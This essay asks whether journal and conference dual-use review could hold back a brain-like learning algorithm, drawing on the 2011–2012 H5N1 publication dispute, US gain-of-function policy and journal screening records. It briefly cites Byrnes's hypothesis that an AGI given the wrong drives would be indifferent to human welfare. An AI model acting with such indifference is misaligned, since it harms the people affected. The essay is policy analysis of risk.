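# Dual-use review at machine learning and neuroscience venues, and whether it could hold back a learning algorithm

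## What is venue-level review, and why might it matter for a learning algorithm?

Venue-level review is a check for possible harm that a scientific journal or conference makes before it publishes a paper. It runs alongside ordinary peer review, in which other specialists judge whether the work is sound and new. The word "venue" covers both because they do the same job in different fields. Biologists and neuroscientists publish mostly in journals, and machine-learning researchers mostly at annual conferences.

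The practice is best known from the life sciences, especially the dispute in 2011 and 2012 over whether two journals should publish in full how laboratories had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus. It is newer in machine learning. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, began requiring authors to include a broader-impact statement, which describes the possible social consequences of their paper, and reviewers to point out ethical problems in the papers they read. A workshop at that year's meeting, *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, discussed both rules.

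Biologists designed this kind of review around germs and toxins, so a discovery about learning itself would be a more unusual case. Suppose someone worked out how the brain learns so much from so little experience, and the same method would run on a computer. If that made very capable AI cheap to build, the decision to publish would be a serious one, and an ordinary journal editor and two or three reviewers might have to make it.

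### Dual use and information hazards

Something is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Nearly all knowledge qualifies, so biosecurity specialists use a narrower category, dual-use research of concern (DURC). The Meselson Center, a biosecurity group at the American research organisation RAND, quotes the US government's definition in its *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025). The definition covers life-science research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that somebody could misapply, "with no, or only minor, modification", to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

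A learning algorithm doesn't fit that definition well. The definition covers only the life sciences, so it excludes a machine-learning paper no matter how dangerous the paper is. A paper on how the brain learns does count as life sciences, but turning a theory of the brain into a working AI system would usually take much more than minor modification.

The broader term is "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He catalogues these hazards but leaves open how common the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of openness. Several of his categories apply here. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that is dangerous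 even without the details, because a "suitably prepared developer" can work those out. His example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Bostrom adds that showing something is possible can help others repeat it. He also describes an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to facts that are already public causes harm.

### The path of a paper

Suppose a university group finds a rule by which cells in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, adjust their connections. In a small simulation, a network that follows the rule learns from very few examples. If the group tries to publish, several people could stop the paper, but what that would achieve depends a lot on who stops it.

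| Step | Who can stop the paper | What remains possible after a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | The investigators, sometimes their funder | Another group may find the same rule |
| Internal clearance | The employer's leadership or review panel, if it has one | Staff may talk, or leave and take the idea with them |
| Preprint | The authors, or the moderators of the server | The authors can post the paper somewhere else |
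| Submission | The journal's editor or the conference's chairs | The authors can submit to another venue |
| Peer review | The editor or chairs, on the reviewers' advice | As above, and the reviewers have now read it |
| Publication | The editor or publisher; a government in rare cases | Any preprint stays online |

The early steps have the most power because few people know the result yet, but their coverage is also the patchiest. The *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* notes that federal dual-use oversight in the United States covers only federally funded research. Many institutions also have no systematic way of deciding whether to disclose a hazardous finding.

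RAND's proposal for its own biosecurity work shows what thorough internal clearance might involve. The lead investigator fills in one form while drafting the project proposal and a second within eight weeks of the project's start, or by its midpoint at the latest. The team repeats both at the end. Managers, joined by an independent review body if needed, score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales. Based on the score, they may let the work proceed, withhold methods or data, or in rare cases halt the project. An investigator who answers "no" to the first question on the first form, which asks whether the project is likely to generate an information hazard, skips the rest of that form. This keeps harmless projects moving, but it also makes the procedure depend heavily on one person's ability to foresee the hazard.

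A few organisations have tried something similar for AI. Conjecture, an AI safety company, published its internal policy on information hazards, which covers information that would bring general AI closer. Our imaginary university group would probably not face such a procedure.

In machine learning, and increasingly in neuroscience, authors commonly post a preprint, a version made public before or without peer review, at about the time they submit. Other laboratories may already be running the code by the time an editor opens the manuscript. Venue-level review therefore usually starts too late to keep the work secret, and one venue's refusal does not prevent another from publishing the paper.

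### Algorithms and trained models

A learning algorithm is the procedure by which a brain or machine changes itself with experience. A trained model is what exists after the procedure has run. The algorithm behind most current AI is a version of gradient descent, and its core fits on one line:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the list of all connection strengths ("weights") in a network, L(w) measures how badly the network performs with those weights (its error), ∇L(w) is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is a small step size. The computer finds this direction, moves the weights a small step the opposite way, and repeats this a very large number of times.

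The trained model is the final value of w. For a network with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, this is a file of about 200 gigabytes. Its owner can keep the file on guarded servers and let the public use the model without handing it over, so a thief has to copy the file. With a dangerous virus there is also something physical to control, because misusing it takes laboratory skill and either a sample or the means to make one.

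An algorithm can't be controlled that way, because a reader who has understood it can explain it to a colleague over lunch. In Bostrom's terms, the weights are a data hazard and the algorithm is an idea hazard. This contrast is slightly too simple, because the one-line formula above was not enough to build a modern AI system. That also took suitable network designs, many engineering tricks, data, and very large numbers of chips. The danger of a one-page algorithm would depend on how much of this it still requires.

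### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies AI safety as a research fellow at Astera, thinks the brain's algorithm would require remarkably little. In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, revised through 2026), he asks how people could safely use an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learned and thought on principles similar to the brain's. He uses "AGI" to mean AI that could, for instance, found and run a large company without human help.

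Byrnes divides the brain into two systems, which Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, picks up nearly everything it knows during life. The steering subsystem, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the inborn drives that make pain bad and food good. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* says that together they run a variation on model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act in ways that get reward, and a model-based system also learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to plan. Programmers who copied the brain's method would have to write the drives themselves. Byrnes argues that the wrong drives would produce an AGI callously indifferent to human welfare, and that no one yet knows which drives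 to write.

Byrnes argues that the method is compact. The cortex consists of roughly 100 million similar units, each with about six layers, and he takes this regularity as a sign that one general learning algorithm is at work throughout. Humans also have some 25,000 genes to specify the whole body, including the brain, so the brain's basic design cannot be very long. Evolution changed rather little between our common ancestors with chimpanzees and us, yet the human brain went on to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution could have prepared it for. Byrnes concludes that a powerful and fairly simple learning method exists, since people are running it, and that neuroscientists have not found it.

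The step that matters most for policy concerns computing power. Byrnes offers as a guess that human-level AGI of this kind could train from scratch on something like a single consumer gaming card, with about a thousandth of the computation that went into leading language models in 2022. OpenAI used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, mostly in that year. Ten Nvidia H100s, data-centre chips from the same year, could perform a thousandth of that, 2 × 10²², in about two months at 40 per cent of their rated speed. Once such a system did anything clearly impressive, Byrnes also expects it to need little further research, perhaps between zero and 30 person-years, to go well past human ability.

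Governments that want to limit dangerous AI have relied heavily on controlling hardware. Training a leading language model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which exporters can refuse to sell and inspectors can count. If a new learning algorithm needed only about ten chips, nobody could track them in every university and start-up in the world. On Byrnes's numbers, tens of thousands of actors could train such a system once the method was known, and knowing the location of every giant data centre would help a government only a little. The method would then be scarcer than the chips, and because ideas in this field spread through papers and shared code, publication becomes a possible point of control.

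Most people working on AI safety doubt the premise. They expect large language models to reach general intelligence through more computing power and a long series of improvements, in which case no single page would be dangerous on its own. Other critics think machine learning has already found most of what the cortex does, or that the brain is too messy to contain a compact learning algorithm.

### What Byrnes says about publishing

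Byrnes says he hopes that people trying to understand the cortex will keep failing until there is a much better plan for safety. He considers theoretical neuroscience, done in obscurity with models that do nothing very impressive, to be the AI research whose findings are most dangerous to spread. But he does not call for censoring neuroscience. He thinks the government is so unlikely to control small experiments and the papers that describe them that he sees no point in discussing it. As a precedent, he cites an earlier attempt by the US government to restrict the export of an algorithm. The restriction failed to stop the algorithm from spreading, and the government then lost in court.

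Byrnes is more sympathetic to researchers choosing to withhold their own work. If a scientist expects someone else to publish the same insight before AGI arrives, he thinks it may make sense to keep it private and work on another problem. Safety researchers will still get the idea eventually, and if it was wrong, little has been lost. He hedges this heavily, because deciding what to withhold means guessing how a science will develop, and the feedback is so poor that a person can be bad at it for years without noticing.

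Two of Byrnes's remarks bear on what a venue can do. The first is that we should worry about more than the ideas that already improve real AI systems at scale. He compares such early ideas to the first rockets in a world that already had modern aircraft. Those rockets would lag far behind aeroplanes, and for quite a while they would not work at all, because they would need parts that nobody had invented, such as rocket fuel. One insight into how the brain works may likewise do nothing useful until the others are found. The second is that somebody has probably already proposed the decisive insight and been ignored, and that the risk grows when a prominent researcher presents it in a keynote or releases working code. A leading venue gives ideas that kind of prominence, so refusing a paper might leave its idea among the thousands that nobody follows up, even if a preprint is online.

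### Two tests

For venue-level review to hold back a learning algorithm, it has to pass two tests.

The first is recognition. Editors or reviewers must be able to tell from the manuscript alone, when it is submitted, that this result is dangerous. They must also be able to tell it apart from the many harmless papers that look much the same, since flagging every study of how brain cells change their connections would not identify the dangerous one.

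Second, refusing the paper must delay others from getting the result for a useful time. The delay runs from the date the venue could have published to the date others have the result anyway, from a preprint, a rival journal or their own work. If capable groups have already read and understood the preprint, the delay is zero. How much delay is useful depends on what people would do with it. A few weeks would hardly advance the safety research that Byrnes wants done first, but several years might. A clumsy refusal could even help others get the result sooner, because an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may, as Bostrom warns, conclude that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it.

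## What happened when journals were asked to withhold the H5N1 results?

The best-known attempt to hold back a finding at the journal stage involved two papers on bird flu. From 1997 the influenza virus H5N1 killed birds in huge numbers. People rarely caught it and didn't easily pass it on, but about 59 per cent of those with a known infection died. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, first published in the journal Nature in May 2012, the US government itself had asked for the research. In 2006 its main medical funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), gathered experts to set priorities for work on bird flu. They wanted experiments on how the virus might evolve to spread from person to person, and NIH paid for several. Robert Webster, a virologist on that panel, recalled that members looked closely at laboratory safety, but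 concerns about misuse "didn't really surface".

Two of the grants went to Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the universities of Wisconsin-Madison and Tokyo. Each group made a form of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier submitted his paper to Science, and Kawaoka submitted his to Nature. Public concern about misuse began in September 2011, when Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta, months before either paper appeared.

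### The request to cut the papers

The government sent both manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts in biology, medicine, security and law. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, some people called for limits on publishing research that terrorists could use. Scientific societies feared censorship and pushed for self-regulation with the help of an advisory board, and the government created the NSABB in 2004. Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired it, said in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* that most of its work had been to push back against harsher rules. By January 2012 the government had asked it to review only six papers. Two of them, in 2005, described the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, and the board cleared both once the authors had explained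 the benefits to public health.

Eight board members received the H5N1 manuscripts by courier on 12 October 2011, with instructions to guard them and destroy them afterwards. The rest of the board soon joined the review. Over five and a half weeks, they exchanged hundreds of emails and held more than 24 hours of conference calls about the two papers, which is far more attention than a journal can give an ordinary submission. On 21 November the board recommended that the journals print the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials, a restriction it had never recommended before.

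In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to release the idea and withhold the data. Its members agreed that the world needed to know that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, and that nobody should publish what an attacker would need to repeat the experiments. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, at first disliked redaction because he saw it as a slippery slope, but he changed his mind when he saw how easily others could repeat the work. Redaction of this kind requires separating an idea from the details needed to use it, which may be impossible with a one-line learning rule.

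Keim did not expect the details to stay secret. In CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), a report from the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre, he pointed out that the details of nuclear bombs had got out too. He hoped the board's request would gain a delay, giving vaccine and drug developers a head start and everyone else time for a broader discussion.

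The US Department of Health and Human Services, to which NIH belongs, adopted the advice and made it public on 20 December 2011 as a non-binding request to the authors and editors. Fouchier's group disagreed but had already sent Science a revised version. Kawaoka's university said it would work with Nature on a text that satisfied the board. Bruce Alberts, the editor-in-chief of Science, said his journal's response would depend heavily on whether the government wrote a transparent plan for giving the missing details to every responsible scientist who asked for them. Nature's editor-in-chief, Philip Campbell, also insisted that flu researchers have access.

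### Why redaction failed

The board could not compel anyone, and it could review a project only when the health department asked. John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, dismissed it as a way of pretending that oversight existed. But the plan broke down over the condition that the editors had attached. The board's lack of power explains little of the failure, because the people it needed in December mostly cooperated, however unwillingly.

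Nobody had built a system for passing sensitive details to vetted readers. About five years earlier, Steinbruner and his colleagues had studied a similar scenario and told the board that the government would need such a system, but this had no effect. The board's 2007 report had also recommended that the government work out strategies for restricted publication. Little came of that either, partly because scientists resisted cumbersome new procedures. When Nature's reporters asked in January 2012 who would design the system, Keim said that this was not the board's job.

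Redaction also faced legal and diplomatic obstacles. NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board in March that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws ruled out any quick arrangement for selective release. Redaction could also have damaged a 2011 agreement, reached at the World Health Organization (WHO) after years of debate, under which countries share flu samples and information. Officials in Indonesia, where H5N1 had nearly ruined poultry farmers, saw the redaction plan as a way to withhold information.

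WHO had already brought 22 experts, most of them flu researchers, to Geneva in mid-February 2012, where Fouchier and Kawaoka presented their work behind closed doors. As Butler reported in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, the experts judged need-to-know sharing impractical and recommended publishing both papers in full, after a delay to explain the research to the public and calm fears about its safety. They also agreed to extend a 60-day moratorium that flu researchers were already observing on similar experiments, until there was a system for reviewing safety and security. The moratorium could delay new results, which redacting two papers could not do, and the board already knew of other work on H5N1 transmission that was close to publication.

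Many people also already knew the results. Fouchier had spoken in Malta, and many flu researchers had seen the papers, according to Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and biodefence expert at Rutgers University. Ebright thought NIH should never have funded the experiments, but he saw little to gain from restricting the papers at this stage. "Information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified," he said in Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

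### The second vote

NIH asked the board to reconsider, and it met on 29 and 30 March 2012. Members read the revised manuscripts for two hours and later questioned both scientists. They came to understand that redaction was no longer an option, so they could only recommend publishing each paper in full or not at all. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's once he had made some scientific clarifications.

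NSABB members applied a rule set out in the board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), which favoured unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk to public health and safety, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. The majority thought the revised papers met neither condition. In their reading, neither paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The press had described the viruses as having both properties in December, but in Geneva the two scientists had explained that the altered viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which had not been clear to everyone.

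The majority also gave more weight to the benefits than the board had in the autumn. New field data, some of it unpublished, suggested that knowing the specific genetic changes could help health officials monitor wild viruses and decide which vaccines to stockpile. Members feared that other countries would cooperate less if the United States withheld information useful to public health. They still told Fouchier to leave out any additional information that would let someone build a virus that was both lethal and airborne.

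The six dissenters read the same manuscript and found it "immediately and directly enabling". As they understood the data, Fouchier's viruses spread through the air and seemed to be as dangerous as the strain he had started from. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, said that no new information had changed his mind, and that he had too little time to assess some data that had not been peer reviewed. The dissenters also doubted the benefits. Wild viruses may evolve along other paths, so officials who watched for the laboratory mutations could miss more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread. If they were right, publication would create the risk immediately, but most of the benefit would come only after surveillance improved.

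Michael Osterholm, a board member who directed the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre, complained in a letter that the meeting's organisers had chosen one-sided presentations that favoured publication. NIH's Amy Patterson, who directed the board, disagreed. But NIH had funded the experiments, and it both managed the board and funded some members' research. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who supported publishing both papers, admitted that the thought of offending his funder had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience.

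Given the options the board had, the 12 to 6 vote is poor evidence of whether the details were safe. Keim said that even the 12 felt uneasy about how dangerous the virus might be, and he and several colleagues would still have preferred controlled access. The split also matters for the test of recognition, because these 18 people could not agree on whether a paper would help someone make a dangerous virus, even with a written definition of dual-use research of concern, months of preparation and the authors in the room. An editor considering a paper on learning would have none of those aids. The early insights that worry Byrnes would also pass the board's near-term rule, since nobody could use them yet.

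In his *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012), issued on 19 April, Collins announced that he and the health secretary accepted the board's advice. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and Science published Fouchier's in June. The board had first seen the manuscripts in October 2011, so readers without inside access waited about seven months for Kawaoka's paper and eight for Fouchier's. Peer review would have taken up part of that time anyway, since Nature had not yet accepted Kawaoka's paper when the government made its request. Many flu researchers had already seen the papers, so they faced almost no delay.

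### Was the knowledge worth the risk?

Supporters of the research could point out that it gave governments a reason to prepare, because it showed that H5N1 could adapt to mammals. Some scientists had thought it never would, since it had not done so in 15 years. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute responsible for infectious disease, argued in 2012 that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature than from a laboratory, and that the need to stay ahead of it justified experiments that might look risky. The details of the results could also help laboratories tell whether a change in a wild virus was a warning sign.

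Opponents of publication started from how flu spreads. Osterholm supported research on the virus, but he could think of no other agent, even among those kept in the most secure laboratories, with the same potential to spread around the world. He also stressed that nobody can take back a published method. Opponents worried about accidents as well as terrorism. In 2011 the board had feared that publication would lead more well-intentioned laboratories to work on such viruses, making an accidental release more likely.

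In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Wain-Hobson rejects almost all of Fauci's case. He objects that nobody weighed the risks against the benefits before the experiments began, and that virologists have never predicted a pandemic. He notes that the next one came from a coronavirus. That point is weaker than he suggests, because a study of one flu virus can be useful without predicting which virus will cause the next pandemic. His objection about timing is harder to answer, and Webster's recollection of the 2006 panel supports it.

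The argument has since widened to gain-of-function research, a loose term that in this dispute means experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) summarise the literature in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*. Imperiale and others argue that, under strict safety rules, such experiments yield important insights into viral evolution and vaccines. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, consider the risk unacceptable even under those rules. Some critics think scientists could get many of the benefits from safer substitutes. Virologists reply that substitutes often fail to reproduce how the real virus behaves.

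Both camps could accept the board's original plan to publish the conclusion, so the argument about publication was over the value of the details. The dissenters seem to have had the stronger argument in the short term, because surveillance could not yet make full use of the details. But the majority was more persuasive about what was practical, since many specialists had already read the papers and no one could offer a working alternative.

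### The Dutch export licence

One government, the Dutch, had the legal power to stop Fouchier from publishing. The American debate surprised Dutch officials, who saw an export licence as their only instrument, according to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. European Union rules require a licence to send certain goods and technology with both civilian and military uses out of the Union, and the Dutch government applied those rules to the manuscript. No European government had before demanded an export licence for a paper bound for an international journal. The rules exempt basic scientific research, so much depended on whether Fouchier's work counted as basic or applied.

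Fouchier at first defied the demand, then applied for the export licence under protest. He otherwise risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The government granted the licence in April 2012, which allowed *Science* to publish the results.

Erasmus Medical Center still went to court, as a matter of principle. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem sided with the government. It reasoned that publication would have broken European law on the spread of biological weapons, according to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). Similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would also need a permit under the ruling, CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported. An appeal court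 in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in mid-2015. It held that the lower court should never have taken the case, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received one. The appeal court therefore did not decide whether a government may require a licence for a scientific paper.

The export licence requirement was the only check in the affair backed by a legal penalty, and it applied to the author rather than the journal. By the time the government issued the licence, an American journal and an American advisory board had held versions of the manuscript for about half a year. Export control works best when officials know about a document before it crosses a border, and they would seldom know about a preprint that early.

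### From journals to funders

Nearly everyone involved agreed that the last weeks before publication were a bad time to start asking these questions. On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, the US government released a policy that moved the first check much earlier. For the first time, every federal agency that funded research had to assess proposals involving certain dangerous pathogens for dual-use risk. Officials could demand changes to an experiment, ask researchers to redact their results voluntarily, classify the work, or withhold funding. Fauci said that NIH had already reviewed its projects and found fewer than ten that needed further management. Ebright called the policy a tremendous step forward but thought it a serious weakness that funders would assess their own projects with no independent check.

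A second policy, in 2014, set out the duties of universities and other research institutions. In 2017 the government added guidance on how departments should review research that could create or strengthen a potential pandemic pathogen. For part of this period it also had a moratorium on some of the riskiest work. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* gives an example of the weakness Ebright had described. In 2016 a committee of NIH scientists had to decide whether a coronavirus project that NIH might fund was too dangerous, and allowed it after an informal discussion. The group campaigns against such research, so its interpretation of the emails should be treated with some caution, but in the arrangement it describes, NIH was judging the risks of research it might itself fund.

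In May 2024 the government combined these rules into a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Scientists would have had to assess their own work from the proposal stage onward, and a review body at their institution would have checked the cases that might fall under the policy. COGR, an association of American research universities, told its members to expect those bodies to have substantially more projects to evaluate. Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers, who supported the policy's aims but found its language so vague that some did not know how to apply it. They also worried that risky research would move to places the policy didn't cover, since it applied only to federally funded work. The participants were invited, so their views may not have been typical, but people in their jobs would have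 had to run the system.

On 5 May 2025, the day before a US policy on oversight of dual-use pathogen research was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy and called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting applications for such work, according to its *Implementation Update*. The deadline passed in September with no new policy (Reason, 2025). Meanwhile, 40 projects stayed on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

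The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bans federal funding for research on biological agents if the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and the result could have serious consequences for society. The seven outcomes include greater transmissibility and a change in the range of hosts. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson concludes that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. NIH commissioned such work in 2006.

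The new policy puts most of the duties on scientists and their employers. Before applying for funding, a lead investigator must decide whether the work meets the policy's definitions and attest to the answer in writing. Each institution that proposes or supports research that might qualify must set up a review body of at least five experts and name an official who certifies its applications under penalty of law. A single independent body for the whole government reviews any project that might qualify and advises the funder. It may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations that work does not qualify. An investigator whose experiment unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If the investigator fails to do so, both the investigator and the institution can lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

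The government advises that journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for research of this kind, and that editors "could consider" reviewing such manuscripts more strictly than usual. Some journals have their own screening policies, but the government doesn't require them or penalize journals that ignore its advice. Investigators may have to warn a publisher before they submit, if the safeguards agreed for their project include this.

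This system would require only paperwork from a laboratory that studies learning in the brain. The policy's definition of life-science research includes neuroscience, so a federally funded group would have to check its proposal and sign. It could truthfully answer "no", because every prohibited outcome involves a biological agent such as a microbe or a toxin. The policy counts an information hazard among the possible consequences for society, but only for research with such an agent. It also does not apply to purely computational research unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns.

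The policy is in force, but parts of it depend on further guidance. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue it and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, keeps projects that may fall under the ban on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could be either too loose or too tight in practice, according to Huxiu. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Privately funded research remains largely outside the ban. Institutions that take federal life-science money must look for such work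 and report it, but stopping it would require a new law. In mid-November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described further limits as something for a working group to explore.

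## How do journals screen manuscripts for dual-use risk?

The American government only advises journals to check for dual-use risk, so editors and publishers devised most of the checks in use. Many date from the years after 2001. Early that year, Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive for rodents reported that their modified mousepox virus killed even immunised mice, and some readers feared that the same method could make smallpox deadlier. After the anthrax letters that autumn, George Poste, who chaired a Defense Department task force on bioterrorism, called on biology to "lose its innocence". Rappert (2014) recounts in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* that Poste wanted procedures for vetting, classifying or otherwise restricting some research. A 2002 law then required federal agencies to safeguard "sensitive but unclassified" information, and scientists worried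 that officials would apply it to basic science.

### The editors' statement of 2003

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes many of the field's journals, urged the National Academy of Sciences to bring together publishers, scientists, security experts and officials. They met in Washington on 9 January 2003. The next day a smaller group, mostly journal editors, met and drafted the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), which Science, Nature and the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) published in February. Its 32 signatories included Poste, several government officials, a representative of the American Library Association and the editor of Neuron, a leading neuroscience journal. Philip Campbell, who was editor of Nature then and when the H5N1 papers arrived, also signed.

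The statement's main rule is that if an editor concludes that the potential harm of publishing a paper outweighs the potential benefit to society, the authors should modify the paper or the journal should not publish it. Each journal may decide how to find such papers. But the signatories also promised to publish work in enough detail for others to reproduce it. The two promises conflict in the hardest cases, because the details needed to reproduce an experiment may also let someone repeat it to cause harm.

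Nearly everyone at the meeting agreed that some information was too dangerous to print, "although we cannot now capture it with lists or definitions". The microbiologist Stanley Falkow objected that this left editors without usable guidance in his reply, *"Statement on scientific publication and security" fails to provide necessary guidelines* (2003). Hagmann reported in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that some people saw the statement as an attempt to pre-empt heavy-handed government rules. The editors were uncomfortable with the role of censor, and PNAS printed the statement under the heading *Uncensored exchange of scientific results* (2003).

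### A manuscript's path through a journal

Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature* and many other journals, has a policy called *Dual Use Research of Concern*. The policy covers much the same threats as the US government's definition but isn't limited to the life sciences. It lists biosecurity, nuclear and chemical threats as examples, and the list isn't exhaustive.

Where regulations on dual-use research exist, authors submitting a paper on a modified virus, for example, should say whether those rules cover their study and, if so, name the authority that approved it and give the reference number. They should also describe how they contained any material that could do harm outside the laboratory. In this declaration, authors mostly report a judgement that someone else has already made, so they may have nothing to declare if no regulation covers their research.

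An editor then has to notice that the paper might be dangerous. The Springer Nature policy doesn't explain how, but in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023) describe how the microbiology society's 16 journals do it. Software searches each manuscript for worrying words and phrases, including the names of germs and toxins on a US government list. People also review it using a set of questions about possible misuse. If either check raises a concern, the editor-in-chief looks at the paper and may pass it to a committee that includes current and former members of the NSABB, the board that reviewed the H5N1 papers.

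Referees and authors can also raise concerns. According to Science Editor, the magazine of the Council of Science Editors, the microbiology society has put checkboxes on its review forms that referees can tick to alert the editor. PNAS and Science have asked authors to flag their own work if it might be research of concern.

Few journals could copy the whole arrangement. Casadevall, Dermody and colleagues (2015), in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, noted that very few had editors with experience in dual-use questions. Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale, two of the five people who wrote that editorial, had gained their experience on the NSABB during the H5N1 dispute.

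If an editor has doubts, Springer Nature may consult outside experts and may require a separate round of peer review on the dual-use risk alone. The editor then weighs the benefit to researchers, society or public health against the risk. Under the 2003 statement, editors should act when the harm outweighs the benefit. Springer Nature's policy is stricter, at least on paper, because it requires the benefit to outweigh the risk before publication. Neither document gives a way to measure benefit or risk. In practice the publisher leans towards openness and expects that the risk will very rarely be too great to publish an otherwise acceptable paper.

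Springer Nature declines a paper if its risks outweigh its benefits. It may also correct, retract or remove a published paper, although removal doesn't delete copies that readers have saved.

This policy would cover the hypothetical paper on how the cortex learns if somebody judged it a threat to safety or security. But the paper would probably pass the early steps unflagged, because its authors would have no regulatory approval to report and software that searches for pathogen names would find none. A referee or editor would have to raise the concern unprompted.

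### What screening has caught

Journals have flagged very few papers in screening and have refused almost none of those. Rappert reports that in a sample of 16,000 manuscripts that the microbiology society's journals received after adopting the 2003 guidance, three went to extra biosecurity review, or about one in 5,300. The Nature Publishing Group, now part of Springer Nature, identified 28 papers with dual-use potential among 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, or about one in 2,600, and rejected none of them for that reason. According to Gordon and colleagues, by 2023 the microbiology society's journals had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, although they had published some with an accompanying editorial.

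In each of the best-known disputes, the editors, committees and advisory boards involved eventually favoured publication. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (2021) lists the disputed papers, which cover the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, two strains of bird flu and the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox.

At least one journal has rejected manuscripts over concerns about misuse. The editorial by Casadevall and colleagues cited a study of 127 editors-in-chief, none of whom had refused a paper on biosecurity grounds alone. Stuart Nightingale, a consultant to NIH, described an exception in a letter responding to the editorial under the same title, *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* (2015). At an international meeting in 2008, an editor said that her journal had rejected two manuscripts because it could not resolve its concerns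 about misuse. One author had refused to change the paper to her satisfaction, and it was later published elsewhere. Nightingale doesn't say whether the other manuscript was published. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but the first shows that a journal can reject a paper over its risks without keeping the information out of print.

The numbers may be low because dangerous papers are rare or because reviewers miss them. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations, because they count only flagged manuscripts and nobody has rechecked the unflagged ones. Some scientists may also have removed sensitive details or dropped a project before submitting.

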